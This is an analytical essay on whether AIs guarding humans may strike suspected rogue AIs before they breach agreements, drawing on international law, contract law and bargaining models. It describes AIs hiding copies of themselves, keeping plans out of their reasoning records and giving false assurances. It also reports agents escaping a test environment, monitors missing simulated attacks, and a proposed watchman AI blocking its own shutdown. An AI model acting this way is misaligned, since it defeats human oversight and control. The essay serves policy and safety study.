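# Preventive and Preemptive Strikes by Protective AIs Against Suspected Rogue AIs

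## Protective AIs, agreements and what a strike would be

A protective AI is an AI system that is loyal to humans as a whole and is tasked with guarding them against other AIs. The idea is part of a body of work on worlds with many powerful AI systems, some of which have goals their developers never intended. Some writers propose that humans make agreements with these systems and that protective AIs enforce the terms. A protective AI may come to suspect that another AI plans to break its agreement or escape human authority, even though that AI has so far done nothing wrong. Police forces, courts and armies have long faced the question of whether to act on suspicion alone, but it has only recently been asked about machines.

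An agreement is a set of terms between humans and an AI that each side expects the other to keep. A breach is an act that violates those terms; a plan or a wish to violate them is not yet a breach. A suspected rogue AI is one that someone believes, but has not shown, to be planning a breach or an escape. A strike is any forcible measure against an AI without its consent, from suspending it for an hour to destroying the machines it runs on. A company that shuts down its own unwilling AI therefore also carries out a strike, even where the law permits the shutdown.

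### What an agreement might contain

The simplest agreement resembles paid work. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a carefully worded prompt that offers a model a reward, such as money or computing power to spend on its favourite tasks, in return for something humans can verify. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a longer deal for AIs that are misaligned, meaning their goals conflict with what humans want, but too weak to overpower humanity. The AI would be safe and useful for a fixed period, for example from 2026 to 2028. Humans would pay it afterwards, once they had verified that it complied and would spend the payment acceptably.

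Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concerns AIs that appear too early to have a good chance of taking over but could help humans stop more dangerous successors. An AI that helps only because of such a deal is not a protective AI in the sense used here, since its loyalty lasts only as long as the deal suits it. It will also doubt that humans will honour their side, so they must offer more generous terms to compensate. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further, proposing legal personhood for AIs, including inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) and of the computing resources they need to exist. Under such an agreement, the human side would be in breach if a protective AI erased another AI on a mistaken suspicion.

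### Why an agreement needs an enforcer

For now, humans have a good deal of leverage over AI systems, which need electricity, chips and people to maintain them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to work out when that leverage is enough. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Let *x* be the share that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI. The AI's independence, θ, runs from 0, where it produces nothing without humans, to 1, where it does not need them at all. Finally, γ is the damage that humans can do to the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. An AI that does not care about humans will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before only if

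*x* < 1 − θ + γ.

Automation of human work and of the chip supply chain pushes θ towards 1. A more capable AI also produces more, so the same damage becomes a smaller fraction of its output and γ shrinks. Mohseni assumes both trends rather than deriving them, and automation may never be complete if new tasks for humans keep appearing. If both trends do continue, the AI has no self-interested reason to keep the bargain.

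*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats promises between AI agents as "cheap talk", because people can start and end such agents at will, and an agent with no lasting reputation has little to lose by lying. Human societies often solve this problem with an outside authority that makes people keep their contracts or pay damages, but damages work poorly when the harm is irreversible. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) therefore argues for preventing breaches regardless of the agent's goals, and describes a program called the Airlock that does this. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract, for example that a payment plus fees stays within a total budget. The Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

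Such a gate removes the need for suspicion about any action that passes through it. But an AI may find a way around the gate, and the contract may not cover every harm, so the enforcer still has to watch and respond. Mohseni concludes that once humans lose their leverage, only another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself can enforce the law on AIs. *Against Coercion* makes the usual case for another AI, that superintelligent enforcers can match the speed and cognitive scale of superintelligent defectors, while humans cannot. In Mohseni's terms, a protective AI is a way to keep γ large as the other AIs grow.

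The enforcer has to be trustworthy too. Mohseni models a population in which AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants give humans a share of theirs and misaligned variants give nothing, so the misaligned ones win unless monitors catch and penalise them often enough. As an invented example, suppose aligned variants give up 10% of their resources, and monitors catch 40% of misaligned variants and take half of each one's resources. The expected penalty is 20%, more than the 10% that misaligned variants save by not sharing, so they die out. But if the monitors come from the same population, misaligned variants turn up among them as they spread, and detection falls. In this example, the expected penalty has dropped to 10% once misaligned variants make up half the population, and beyond that point they take over. Mohseni advises drawing monitors from outside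 the population they watch, which would rule out a protective AI that is a near copy of its suspects.

### Two designs for a protective AI

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman proposes that a leading power or coalition build one artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI well beyond human ability, with the narrow job of keeping world peace. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a minimal government protects people from violence and theft and preserves its own monopoly on force. Neyman imagines a time when countries such as the United States and China are racing towards ASI, the shift from human to machine decision-making will take a year or two, and researchers have largely learned how to build AIs they can trust. The watchman could then be the central part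 of a treaty between the rivals.

The watchman's central duty is to prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. Neyman expects it to do this mostly through warnings. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the attack would fail, and if Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring people. He regards rival superintelligences as the biggest threat to the watchman's ability to keep the peace. The watchman would therefore either prevent training runs that might create one, or audit the new system to make sure it would do nothing the watchman would want to stop. It would also keep improving itself and raise the level of capability it considers safe, so that AI development is not frozen permanently. It would block attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed at its creation. Neyman suggests that amending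 or retiring it should require a consensus of the major powers.

Blocking a training run is the purest case of acting on suspicion, because the AI does not exist yet and cannot have made or broken any agreement. If a treaty forbids such runs, the country that starts one is in breach, and stopping it is ordinary treaty enforcement. Without such a treaty, the protective AI is acting only on what the new system might become. An audit is gentler than a ban and, unlike a ban, provides some evidence about the system.

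Neyman's plan requires the builders to get the watchman's goals right and the watchman to stay by far the most capable AI in the world. One commenter on the post also doubted that an impartial judge would work, since powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial human judges when they could have. Neyman offers a fallback in which the United States and China each build a watchman and oversee each other's allies, though he leaves open what happens when the two disagree.

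Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, start from a messier world, in which several actors own AIs strong enough to attempt a takeover. Their defensive AI is intent-aligned, which means that it does what its human controllers want. Those controllers have to obey the law, so the defensive AI does too, while a hostile AI can hack servers, steal money and manipulate people. The defender has some advantages of its own, such as lawful funds, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. How much it may do depends on its legal form, and Barten and Martin distinguish five:

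- An AI security company defends its clients' systems against clear attackers, and has few legal options outside its clients' own servers.
- An AI police force has wider powers, but only within its state's territory and only once the offending AI has broken a law.
- An AI army can act abroad under the law of war, though typically not against its own state's citizens. Other states may treat what it does as an act of war.
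- An AI security service can operate in secret, at home or abroad, and sometimes outside local law. Discovery can bring escalation.
- An AI sovereign has taken over the functions of a state, or closely advises its chief executive, and can do whatever the constitution allows.

The owner's approval matters as much as the form of the strike. An owner who has lost control of an AI will probably welcome help, and with that permission the defender may lawfully stop it. Approval is harder to get from an owner who wants the AI to take over, perhaps because they think it would run the world better, or from one who does not believe it is dangerous. Barten and Martin think that without approval, perhaps only an AI police force could step in, and only after the AI had broken a law. They also point out that an AI might take over by persuasion and other lawful means, which would give the police no grounds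 to step in.

The company and the police, the two forms closest to ordinary law enforcement, are the least able to strike before a breach. The army and the security service have more room to act early, but they bring a risk of war. The scheme assumes that AIs are property with human owners. Barten and Martin accept that it would need expanding if the law made AIs responsible for their own actions.

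### What a strike can consist of

The measures differ a great deal in what they cost a wrongly suspected AI, and above all in whether anyone can reverse them.

| Measure | What it does | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Stops the AI; the operator keeps its weights and current state | Yes, by restarting it from the saved state |
| Loss of computing power or network access | Slows or halts the AI, or cuts it off from outside systems | Yes, though interrupted work may be lost |
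| Seizure | Puts its weights, accounts or hardware in someone else's hands | Partly: the new holder can give them back but may have kept a copy |
| Deletion | Erases the weights and saved state | Only if a copy survives |
| Physical destruction | Wrecks the chips or the buildings that house them | Not for the hardware or for injured people; the AI may survive elsewhere |

The order is rough. An abrupt power cut that erases an AI's working memory harms it more than a careful suspension does, and a brief loss of network access harms it less.

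The largest step in the table is from seizure to deletion. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) distinguish an off-switch, which keeps an AI's weights and state, from a kill-switch, which destroys them. They argue that if the law one day recognised some AIs as persons with a right to continued existence, suspending such an AI would restrict its liberty, as quarantine restricts a human's, but would not end its existence. They imagine a "police AI", with no personhood of its own, that temporarily disables other AIs when they show predefined signs of risk. Unlike detained humans, who live through their detention and lose that part of their lives, a suspended AI would on this account experience nothing and could resume where it stopped. Keeping the weights is also practical, since Anthropic has committed to preserving those of every model it releases publicly for at least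 the company's lifetime.

Alexander and Simon slightly overstate their case when they claim that a suspended system loses no future opportunities. An AI whose deal requires it to be useful from 2026 to 2028 does lose an opportunity if a protective AI suspends it for all of 2027. They do concede that permanent suspension amounts to deletion.

The harshest measures may not work even against an AI that really is rogue. In a paper for the research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer considered ways to stop a rogue AI that had already spread across the world. Shutting down the internet would severely disrupt essential services and would probably still fail, because the network has many redundant routes. A specialised "hunter/killer AI" would be more precise, but Vermeer calls the idea speculative and warns that humans might lose control of it too.

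### An unusual target

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows that an AI can copy itself, split, merge with others and vanish. Most thinking about force assumes a target with one body in one place, which fits AIs badly. In the paper's hypothetical, set in 2030, a household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies enlist agents built on other companies' models, and three months later the FBI comes to the door because the network has been using a defence contractor's access point. Some of the agents stopped running long ago, and no company will claim the one that approved the connection. A protective AI called in at that stage would not know whom to strike.

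Their concern is legal liability, but the same reasoning applies to strikes. A penalty deters only if it falls on the AI that misbehaved, and it is unclear what counts as one AI. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* leaves open whether the unit is a model's weights, one running instance with its own prompt, or a larger system made of many instances. A popular model may run as thousands of instances at once, all with the same weights. If one behaves suspiciously, a strike on that instance alone may leave the cause in place in all the others. But a strike on the whole model stops the work of every customer who relies on it, most of whom have seen nothing wrong.

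Copying also changes what the measures in the table achieve. Deletion removes a threat only if it reaches every copy, and a rogue AI has good reason to hide one. An honest AI is less likely to have a hidden backup, so a mistaken strike is more likely to destroy it completely.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, to make AIs easier to identify. Humans would own it, AIs would run it, and every action in its name would need a unique digital certificate. Since the AIs in charge would depend on its money and computing power, they would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and over time the corporation would behave like a single agent. A protective AI could then cut off one corporation's resources and know which agent it was targeting. An AI that had escaped its owners and ran on stolen servers would have no certificate to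 trace.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Companies already use AI to watch and stop their own agents. OpenAI rebuilt its response system after its agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says it wants shutdown to be fully autonomous in severe cases.

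It is less certain how well such monitors work. For a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitors caught eight attacks every time and missed half of the 40 every time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

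Commercial tools follow the same pattern. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reports that Nvidia has announced an open-source platform for monitoring agents and potentially quarantining them. Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to investigate the attack on its systems because the safety limits on American models hindered the investigation.

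All of these tools work on the operator's own systems or those of customers who have signed up, roughly like Barten and Martin's security company. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed going further with AI chips that would not run without a valid licence, so that whoever issues the licences could cut off an AI regardless of what its owner wanted. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says that they need hardening against tampering and that the countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. Neither Axios nor Bomey and Sabin report that any government, court or international body has authorised an AI to act against someone else's system.

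## Preemption, prevention and enforcement

The case for a strike by a protective AI depends heavily on its timing. Enforcement comes after a breach. A preemptive strike is meant to stop a breach that the striker believes is about to happen, and a preventive strike is meant to stop one that may happen later or never. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) similarly defines preventive military force as force against harm that is neither under way nor imminent.

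Suppose an agreement allows an AI to run only on its operator's servers. On Monday the AI works out how to copy its weights to another network. On Wednesday it saves a hidden, idle copy on a rented server abroad. At noon on Friday it starts the copy. A protective AI that suspends it on Monday strikes preventively. Suspending it a few seconds before noon on Friday, as it prepares the start command, is preemptive, and suspending it a few seconds after noon is enforcement. A suspension on Wednesday is harder to classify, because the AI has made a breach much easier but could still delete the copy and comply with the agreement. Governments and lawyers have argued about similar cases since the 1830s.

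### The Caroline and Article 51

In 1837 rebels against British rule in Upper Canada held Navy Island in the Niagara River, and American sympathisers supplied them by steamboat. On the night of 29 December, Canadian militiamen crossed into the United States, drove the crew off the boat, the *Caroline*, and set it on fire. Britain defended the raid as self-defence. In a note of 24 April 1841, the American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, answered that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Forcese's *Trigger* also gives the less familiar second half of the formula, which requires the defender to do nothing unreasonable or excessive and to keep its action within the necessity that justified it.

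Lawyers usually divide the formula into necessity, proportionality and imminence. They still disagree about whether the raid met the formula. *The Merits of the Case* cites a historian who thought it hardly did, and many scholars, then and now, who believe it did.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves each state's "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Some lawyers take the phrase about an armed attack to mean that a state must wait until the attack has begun. Others infer from the word "inherent" that the older right, including Webster's right to act against an imminent attack, continued after 1945. If these readings were applied to an agreement with an AI, the strict one would allow only enforcement, and the looser one would allow enforcement and preemption but not prevention. Like most authorities,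 Buchanan and Keohane treat preventive force as unlawful unless the Security Council has authorised it.

Even the looser reading needs a definition of "imminent". According to Buchanan and Keohane, the word usually covers both missiles already in the air and armies that have mobilised with apparently aggressive intent. A missile in flight will land unless someone stops it, but an army can sit at a border for a month and go home, so calling its attack imminent involves a guess about what its commanders want.

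### Walzer's conditions and the war of 1967

The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that Webster's formula was too strict, since it would let a state do little more than respond to an attack already on its way. He proposed "sufficient threat" as the standard instead, with three conditions. The other side must have shown an intent to injure, it must be preparing actively enough to make that intent dangerous, and waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, must greatly increase the risk.

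Walzer's main example was Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, which he judged legitimate. In the preceding weeks Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai desert, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser announced that if war came, the goal would be the destruction of Israel. Waiting also favored Egypt, because Israel's army was made up mostly of reservists who could not stay away from their jobs for long, whereas Egypt could leave its forces in place indefinitely.

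Walzer defended Israel's first strike in 1967 while accepting that Nasser would probably have been content to keep the straits closed and his army on the border without a war. His test is therefore whether a reasonable government, seeing what Israel saw, would have felt itself in serious danger, which is looser than requiring that an attack was really coming. A protective AI that adopted this test would sometimes strike an AI that was never going to breach anything, and the strike would still be justified by Walzer's standard. But he does not think an adversary's growing strength is enough to justify a strike, or hostility without preparation.

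### The 2002 strategy

*Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the White House's National Security Strategy of September 2002, argued that the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat". It said that lawyers had usually tied imminence to a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces, but that terrorists and "rogue states" would use weapons that they could hide, deliver covertly and fire without warning. The chapter also argued that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting early, even if "uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack.

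The strategy called this preemption, but by the definitions above, much of it is prevention. An analysis from Brookings, a think tank, describes it as a formal doctrine of preventive force and a departure in policy, although the United States had used such force before. Official explanations also blurred the two terms. DVIDS's *U.S. National Security Strategy Based on American Values*, a US military news article, defines preemption as attacking a threat before it materialises and gives 1967 as the classic case. That definition would cover a strike made ten years before an invasion as well as one made ten minutes before.

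The concealment argument is stronger for AIs than for states, since an AI needs no troops and can hide a copy of itself more easily than a country can hide a warhead. The argument about the size of the threat is more troubling because it lets a large enough harm make up for weak evidence. If the harm is permanent loss of human control, almost any probability above zero could be enough to justify a strike, and a protective AI that reasoned this way would have grounds to strike nearly every capable AI. The White House promised that the United States would not use force in every case and that its reasons would be clear, and it warned other nations against using preemption as a pretext for aggression. But it offered no rule for telling a pretext from a genuine case for preemption, and the United States invaded Iraq six months later.

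### A refusal before the due date

Contract law also allows a party to respond before a breach occurs. In April 1852, De la Tour engaged Hochster as a courier to accompany him on a three-month tour of Europe beginning on 1 June. On 11 May, De la Tour wrote that he had changed his mind. Hochster sued on 22 May, and De la Tour's lawyers argued that nobody could break a promise to employ someone from 1 June before that date.

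In *Hochster v De la Tour* (1853) the English court sided with the courier. Lord Campbell, the Chief Justice, reasoned that a contract to do something on a future date creates a relationship at once, and that each party implicitly promises not to undermine it in the meantime. He also thought it wasteful to make Hochster sit idle and refuse other work until June just to keep his right to sue.

Anticipatory repudiation is a clear refusal to perform a contract before performance is due. It counts as a breach once the other party chooses to treat it as one. Complaining or asking for better terms is not a refusal, but conduct can be if it makes performance impossible, such as selling a promised house to someone else. The injured party may also wait until the due date, which usually gives the other side time to reconsider.

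Hochster's remedy was damages and the freedom to take another job, with no right to force De la Tour to travel. If an AI refuses to keep its side of a deal, the contract-law response is likewise to stop paying it and claim compensation. Forcible measures need a further ground, either a clause in the agreement that provides for them or a danger that would justify force regardless of the breach.

### Preparing for a breach

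In *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros*, a dispute about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice (1997) had to decide what follows when one side prepares to breach an agreement while insisting that it is keeping it. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in a 1977 treaty to build and run the dams together. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing risks to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water. Czechoslovakia then planned a substitute, known as Variant C, on its own territory and began building it in November 1991. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end six days later. In October Czechoslovakia dammed the river and diverted 80 to 90% of its water into a canal that fed its power plant.

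The court held that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty when it diverted the water, not when it built the works to do so. Before the diversion, it could have abandoned the project if the two governments had reached an agreement. The judges said more generally that preparatory actions often precede a wrongful act but are distinct from it. Hungary's notice was therefore premature, because there was no breach to respond to in May 1992. Hungary had also prejudiced its right to end the treaty by breaking it first.

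This seems consistent with *Hochster*, even though Czechoslovakia had told Hungary in July 1991 that it would keep working towards operating the plant. De la Tour's letter left nothing to negotiate, whereas Czechoslovakia had never renounced the treaty. It claimed that Variant C was the closest it could come to carrying the treaty out, and in January 1992 it offered to stop if a joint committee of experts found that the ecological damage outweighed the benefits.

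The judgment also rules out countermeasures against a breach that a state merely expects. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that international law allows an injured state to take in response to a wrong. The court required that a countermeasure respond to a wrong already committed, follow a demand that the wrongdoer stop or make amends, and be commensurate with the injury.

Hungary also pleaded necessity, which excuses a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to escape a "grave and imminent peril". The court's remarks on imminence concern only necessity, which differs from self-defence. Necessity may still be the better model for a protective AI. If humans have promised to keep an AI running, a strike against it breaks that promise, and they need an excuse.

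The court held that fear of a possible peril does not suffice, because imminence means immediacy or proximity and "goes far beyond the concept of 'possibility'". But a distant peril can count as imminent if, at the time of acting, it is established that its distance makes it no less certain and inevitable, an exception that helps anyone worried about slow dangers. Hungary could not show that. A committee of its own Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were complete. Hungary also had other options, such as dumping gravel downstream to protect the riverbed and treating Budapest's water, and the court did not accept their greater cost as a reason to reject them.

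A state also cannot plead necessity if it helped cause the peril, or if its action seriously impairs an essential interest of the other party. The state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. If humans withheld a promised payment and an AI then began to prepare its escape, the humans would be poorly placed to plead necessity. Deleting an AI also damages its interests about as much as anything could, so the plea fits suspension much better.

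### Imminence when nobody mobilises

Webster's formula assumes that a defender can see the attack coming and still has a little time to act. A defender facing a rogue AI may have neither warning nor time. The decisive act, such as starting a copy of itself or publishing its own weights, can take a few seconds, and the preparations may look like ordinary computer traffic. A human committee that waited until the act was imminent would usually learn about it afterwards.

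Three seconds may be plenty of time, though, for a fast enough guard with access to the suspect's systems to check a log, compare it with the agreement and freeze a process. A strict imminence requirement could therefore still work inside one company's data centre. It is much less useful when the guard cannot see the servers the suspect runs on, or when the act cannot be undone once it starts.

The option of suspending an AI also affects how Webster's test applies. The test requires that a defender have "no choice of means", but a guard that can reach an AI nearly always has a gentler option than deletion. Freezing the AI for an hour also gives the guard time to deliberate, which Webster assumed a defender would lack. An imminent breach could therefore justify a freeze, but a decision to delete the AI would have to rest on what an inquiry found during the freeze.

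Imminence has always been a proxy for two other conditions, that an attack is likely and that time for diplomacy is running out. In 1967, the tanks massed at Israel's border were evidence of both. With an AI, one condition can hold without the other. A rogue AI might be certain to defect, but not for two years, while a harmless one might be about to move beyond everyone's reach this afternoon.

### The last chance to act

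Some lawyers would let a state strike in the "last window of opportunity" to stop an attack, even if the attack is some way off. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* quotes the Chatham House Principles, a British statement of the law on self-defence, which make imminence depend on the nature of the threat and on whether the defender can still deal with it effectively. The argument is that waiting for an attack to come close could be catastrophic when the threat is from terrorists or weapons of mass destruction.

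The "last window of opportunity" test is weak as a statement of current law. Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) counts about four states in favour of it. One of them, Israel, is included because of a letter to the Security Council that used the phrase without expressly claiming self-defence. Supporters don't see the silence of the other 190 or so states as an obstacle, but the article objects that customary law does not form that way.

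The test also has a fault that matters more for AIs than its legal standing. On its own, it shows when the defender's options run out but not whether the suspect is rogue. Suppose an AI will move at midnight to a data centre that a protective AI cannot enter. The last chance to stop it is just before midnight, whether the probability that it is rogue is 90% or one in a thousand, and even if it is honest and moving only because its owner found cheaper servers. This is why critics fear that the test can justify almost anything. A defender can even create a last chance by neglecting a problem until only force is left.

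The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how the test works in practice. The International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* reports that the United States and Israel justified the 2025 strikes by claiming that Iran was in the final stages of assembling a nuclear device, and that Israel has not released most of the specific intelligence. Outsiders therefore could not check the claim on which the argument rested. The two countries attacked again in 2026, which casts some doubt on the idea that 2025 was the last window for action, although a supporter could answer that the first strikes extended the window.

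Just Security describes a broad consensus forming among international lawyers that Iran had neither attacked nor been about to attack before the 2026 operation. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of military law who had been open to the case for the 2025 strikes, saw no similar justification for those in 2026. So a broad view of imminence does exclude some strikes, provided that those applying it still ask about intent. According to Middle East Eye, a threat is legally imminent only if there is clear evidence that the other state intends to strike and a narrow window in which to prevent it. The lawyer Marko Milanovic told the outlet that Iran had no nuclear weapon and that there was no proof its leaders would have used one against the two countries.

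The test's treatment of time remains useful. Waiting usually brings information but reduces the ability to act. As Buchanan and Keohane point out, Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but by then Germany was harder to stop. The last chance to act is the latest moment at which a protective AI has to decide, but it has no bearing on what the AI should decide. The AI can often postpone that moment. For example, a guard that can delay the midnight transfer for a day has not yet reached its last chance.

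### Four cases

An AI might announce, a year into a deal to do safe and useful work, that it will stop cooperating in the final year. Under *Hochster*, that is a breach if the refusal is clear. Clarity is harder to establish with an AI than it was with De la Tour's letter, because models write such sentences in stories or when users coax them, and one instance among thousands may not represent the rest. A protective AI would need to ask again outside the original conversation, and direct the question to whatever counts as the party to the agreement. If the answer is the same, the humans can withhold payment and end the deal as a matter of enforcement. If the AI announced that it would escape that night, there would also be the question of whether a breach was imminent.

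If the agreement does not mention copies, an AI that hides a copy of itself is in roughly Czechoslovakia's position in early 1992, because it has prepared something that it could still abandon. Czechoslovakia built its dam openly, though. Concealment makes an innocent explanation less likely, but it does not by itself turn preparation into a breach. A strike while the copy sat idle would be preventive, as on the Wednesday of the invented example. If the AI broke into someone's server to store the copy, it may have committed a separate offence, to which the police could respond. The court in *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* took a similar view of violations of other rules, which may justify countermeasures but do not end the treaty.

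A third AI mentions defection once in its reasoning. It has not told anyone it will refuse and has prepared nothing, so it meets neither *Hochster* nor Walzer's second condition, and a strike on that basis would clearly be preventive. The court's phrase about apprehending a possible peril fits this case well. A remedy from American commercial law also fits. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a party to a sale who has reasonable grounds to doubt that the other will perform may demand adequate assurance in writing, and may suspend its own performance in the meantime where that is commercially reasonable. If the other party gives no such assurance within a reasonable time, at most thirty days, it is treated as having repudiated the contract.

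Finally, an AI might gain a dangerous ability, such as breaking into secure networks, and not use it. This case involves no intent, preparation or refusal, so only the reasoning of the 2002 strategy, or an unqualified last-chance test, would permit a strike.

### Writing early warnings into the agreement

The parties can change where some of these lines fall when they draft the terms. In the hidden-copy case, a clause that bans undisclosed copying makes Wednesday's act a breach, so a protective AI that responds to it is enforcing the agreement. English criminal law uses the same device by making it an offence to go out equipped for burglary, which lets the police act before a break-in.

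The protective AI no longer has to prove that the suspected AI meant to run the copy, only that the copy exists and that nobody declared it. Other duties could work the same way.

| Early-warning duty | What becomes a breach | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every copy | Keeping an undeclared one | Someone still has to find it |
| Answer a demand for assurance by a deadline | Silence or refusal | A rogue AI can give a false assurance |
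| Leave activity logs and reasoning records intact | Tampering with them | The AI may keep its plans out of the records |
| Report new dangerous abilities and admit auditors | Concealment or obstruction | The AI may not know what it can do |

A thirty-day deadline is long for a system that can act in seconds, but two AIs could exchange a demand and an answer almost instantly. The deadline would still have to give an honest AI enough time to deal with a network fault or a confused request.

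A breach of an early-warning duty does not justify every kind of strike. The court's requirement that a response be commensurate with the injury would still be a sensible rule. An undeclared copy, for example, might justify freezing the AI and tracing its copies, but not deleting it. The duties should also be easy for a well-meaning AI to keep. An AI that fears a mistaken deletion has an honest reason to want a backup, so the agreement could let a third party hold one. A secret second copy would then be much more suspicious. If drafters instead made any thought of defection a breach, every preventive strike would count as enforcement, and the AI would have a reason to stop writing its thoughts down. Governments argued before the 2003 war over whether Iraq was in "material breach" of its disarmament terms, which suggests that such wording can matter a great deal.

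However it is drafted, an agreement cannot bind an AI that never accepted it. Only general law could. Better drafting also does little about the AI with the dangerous ability. A clause can require it to report the ability, but if the ability came from training that its operator chose, treating the ability itself as a breach would punish the AI for the operator's decision. If the AI reports promptly and lets the auditors in, it has kept every term. Any strike against it would then be preventive, and would have to be justified by what it might do once it is stronger.

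## The argument that waiting lets a rogue AI grow too strong

The case for striking an AI early is that it may grow stronger each month even while it keeps every term of its agreement. Suppose humans can restrain the AI today but may be unable to next year. Once nobody can enforce the agreement, the AI will have little reason to keep terms it accepted when it was weak. If a strike today would probably succeed with losses humans can bear, they seem to do better by striking now than by waiting for a fight they will lose. Political scientists have studied this "better now than later" reasoning for decades in wars between states.

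### Why both sides usually prefer a deal

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that under very broad conditions there is therefore some settlement that both would prefer to fighting, so anyone explaining a war has to say why they failed to reach it. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this bargaining model to humans and AIs that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with human goals.

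In the model, humans and an AI compete for a prize worth 1. If they fight, humans win with probability *p*, and the fight destroys a share *d* of the prize. Fighting is therefore worth *p*(1 − *d*) to humans and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the AI. With even odds and a fifth of the prize destroyed, it is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. Both sides then prefer peace to fighting if humans get between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize, since that leaves the AI at least 0.4. For any *p* and *d*, the humans' share can lie between *p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). (Goldstein's text omits the "1 −" at the upper end, which would leave no range when the odds are even.) The range is always *d* wide, because peace preserves the share of the prize that a fight would destroy.

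A deal can still fail if humans and the AI disagree about the odds of winning a fight. If humans put their own chance at 70% and the AI puts its own at 60%, they expect to get 0.56 and 0.48 of the prize by fighting. Those shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no split satisfies both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely, since test scores do not translate into a chance of victory, there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from, and many humans may assume that AIs will always be docile. This is a reason to measure AIs better, but hardly a reason to strike them. The argument from growth is harder to answer because it applies even when both sides know the odds exactly.

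### When the odds are about to change

Goldstein extends the model to two rounds, each with its own prize. If the two sides fight in the first round, the winner also takes the second prize. If they make a deal, the AI grows stronger before the second round, and the humans' chance of victory falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂.

Goldstein gives no formula for this, but one follows from his description. Fighting now is worth 2*p*₁(1 − *d*) to humans. The most the AI can offer them in the first round is the entire prize, worth 1. In the second round it has no reason to offer more than they could get by fighting then, which is *p*₂(1 − *d*). So humans gain by fighting now if

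2*p*₁(1 − *d*) > 1 + *p*₂(1 − *d*).

With a fifth of the prize destroyed, the result depends on how far the odds fall:

| Humans' chance now | Humans' chance later | Value of fighting now | Best value of peace | Better for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.12 | 1.24 | Peace |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.44 | 1.48 | Peace |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.44 | 1.08 | War |

Even in the first row, the AI has to give up at least 88% of the first prize to make waiting worthwhile for humans. In the last row, even the whole first prize is not enough. The AI would still much rather make that deal than fight, since it would get 0.92 from the deal and expects only 0.16 from a fight. It would gladly promise humans a good part of the second prize too, but when the time came it would be strong enough to break the promise. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to a fight but one cannot be trusted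 to keep the deal later.

If someone could guarantee humans 0.44 of the second prize, peace would be worth 1.44 to them, the same as fighting, and the AI would keep 0.56. A reliable enforcer is therefore a substitute for an early strike, and the people who most fear an AI's growth have the most reason to invest in an enforcer.

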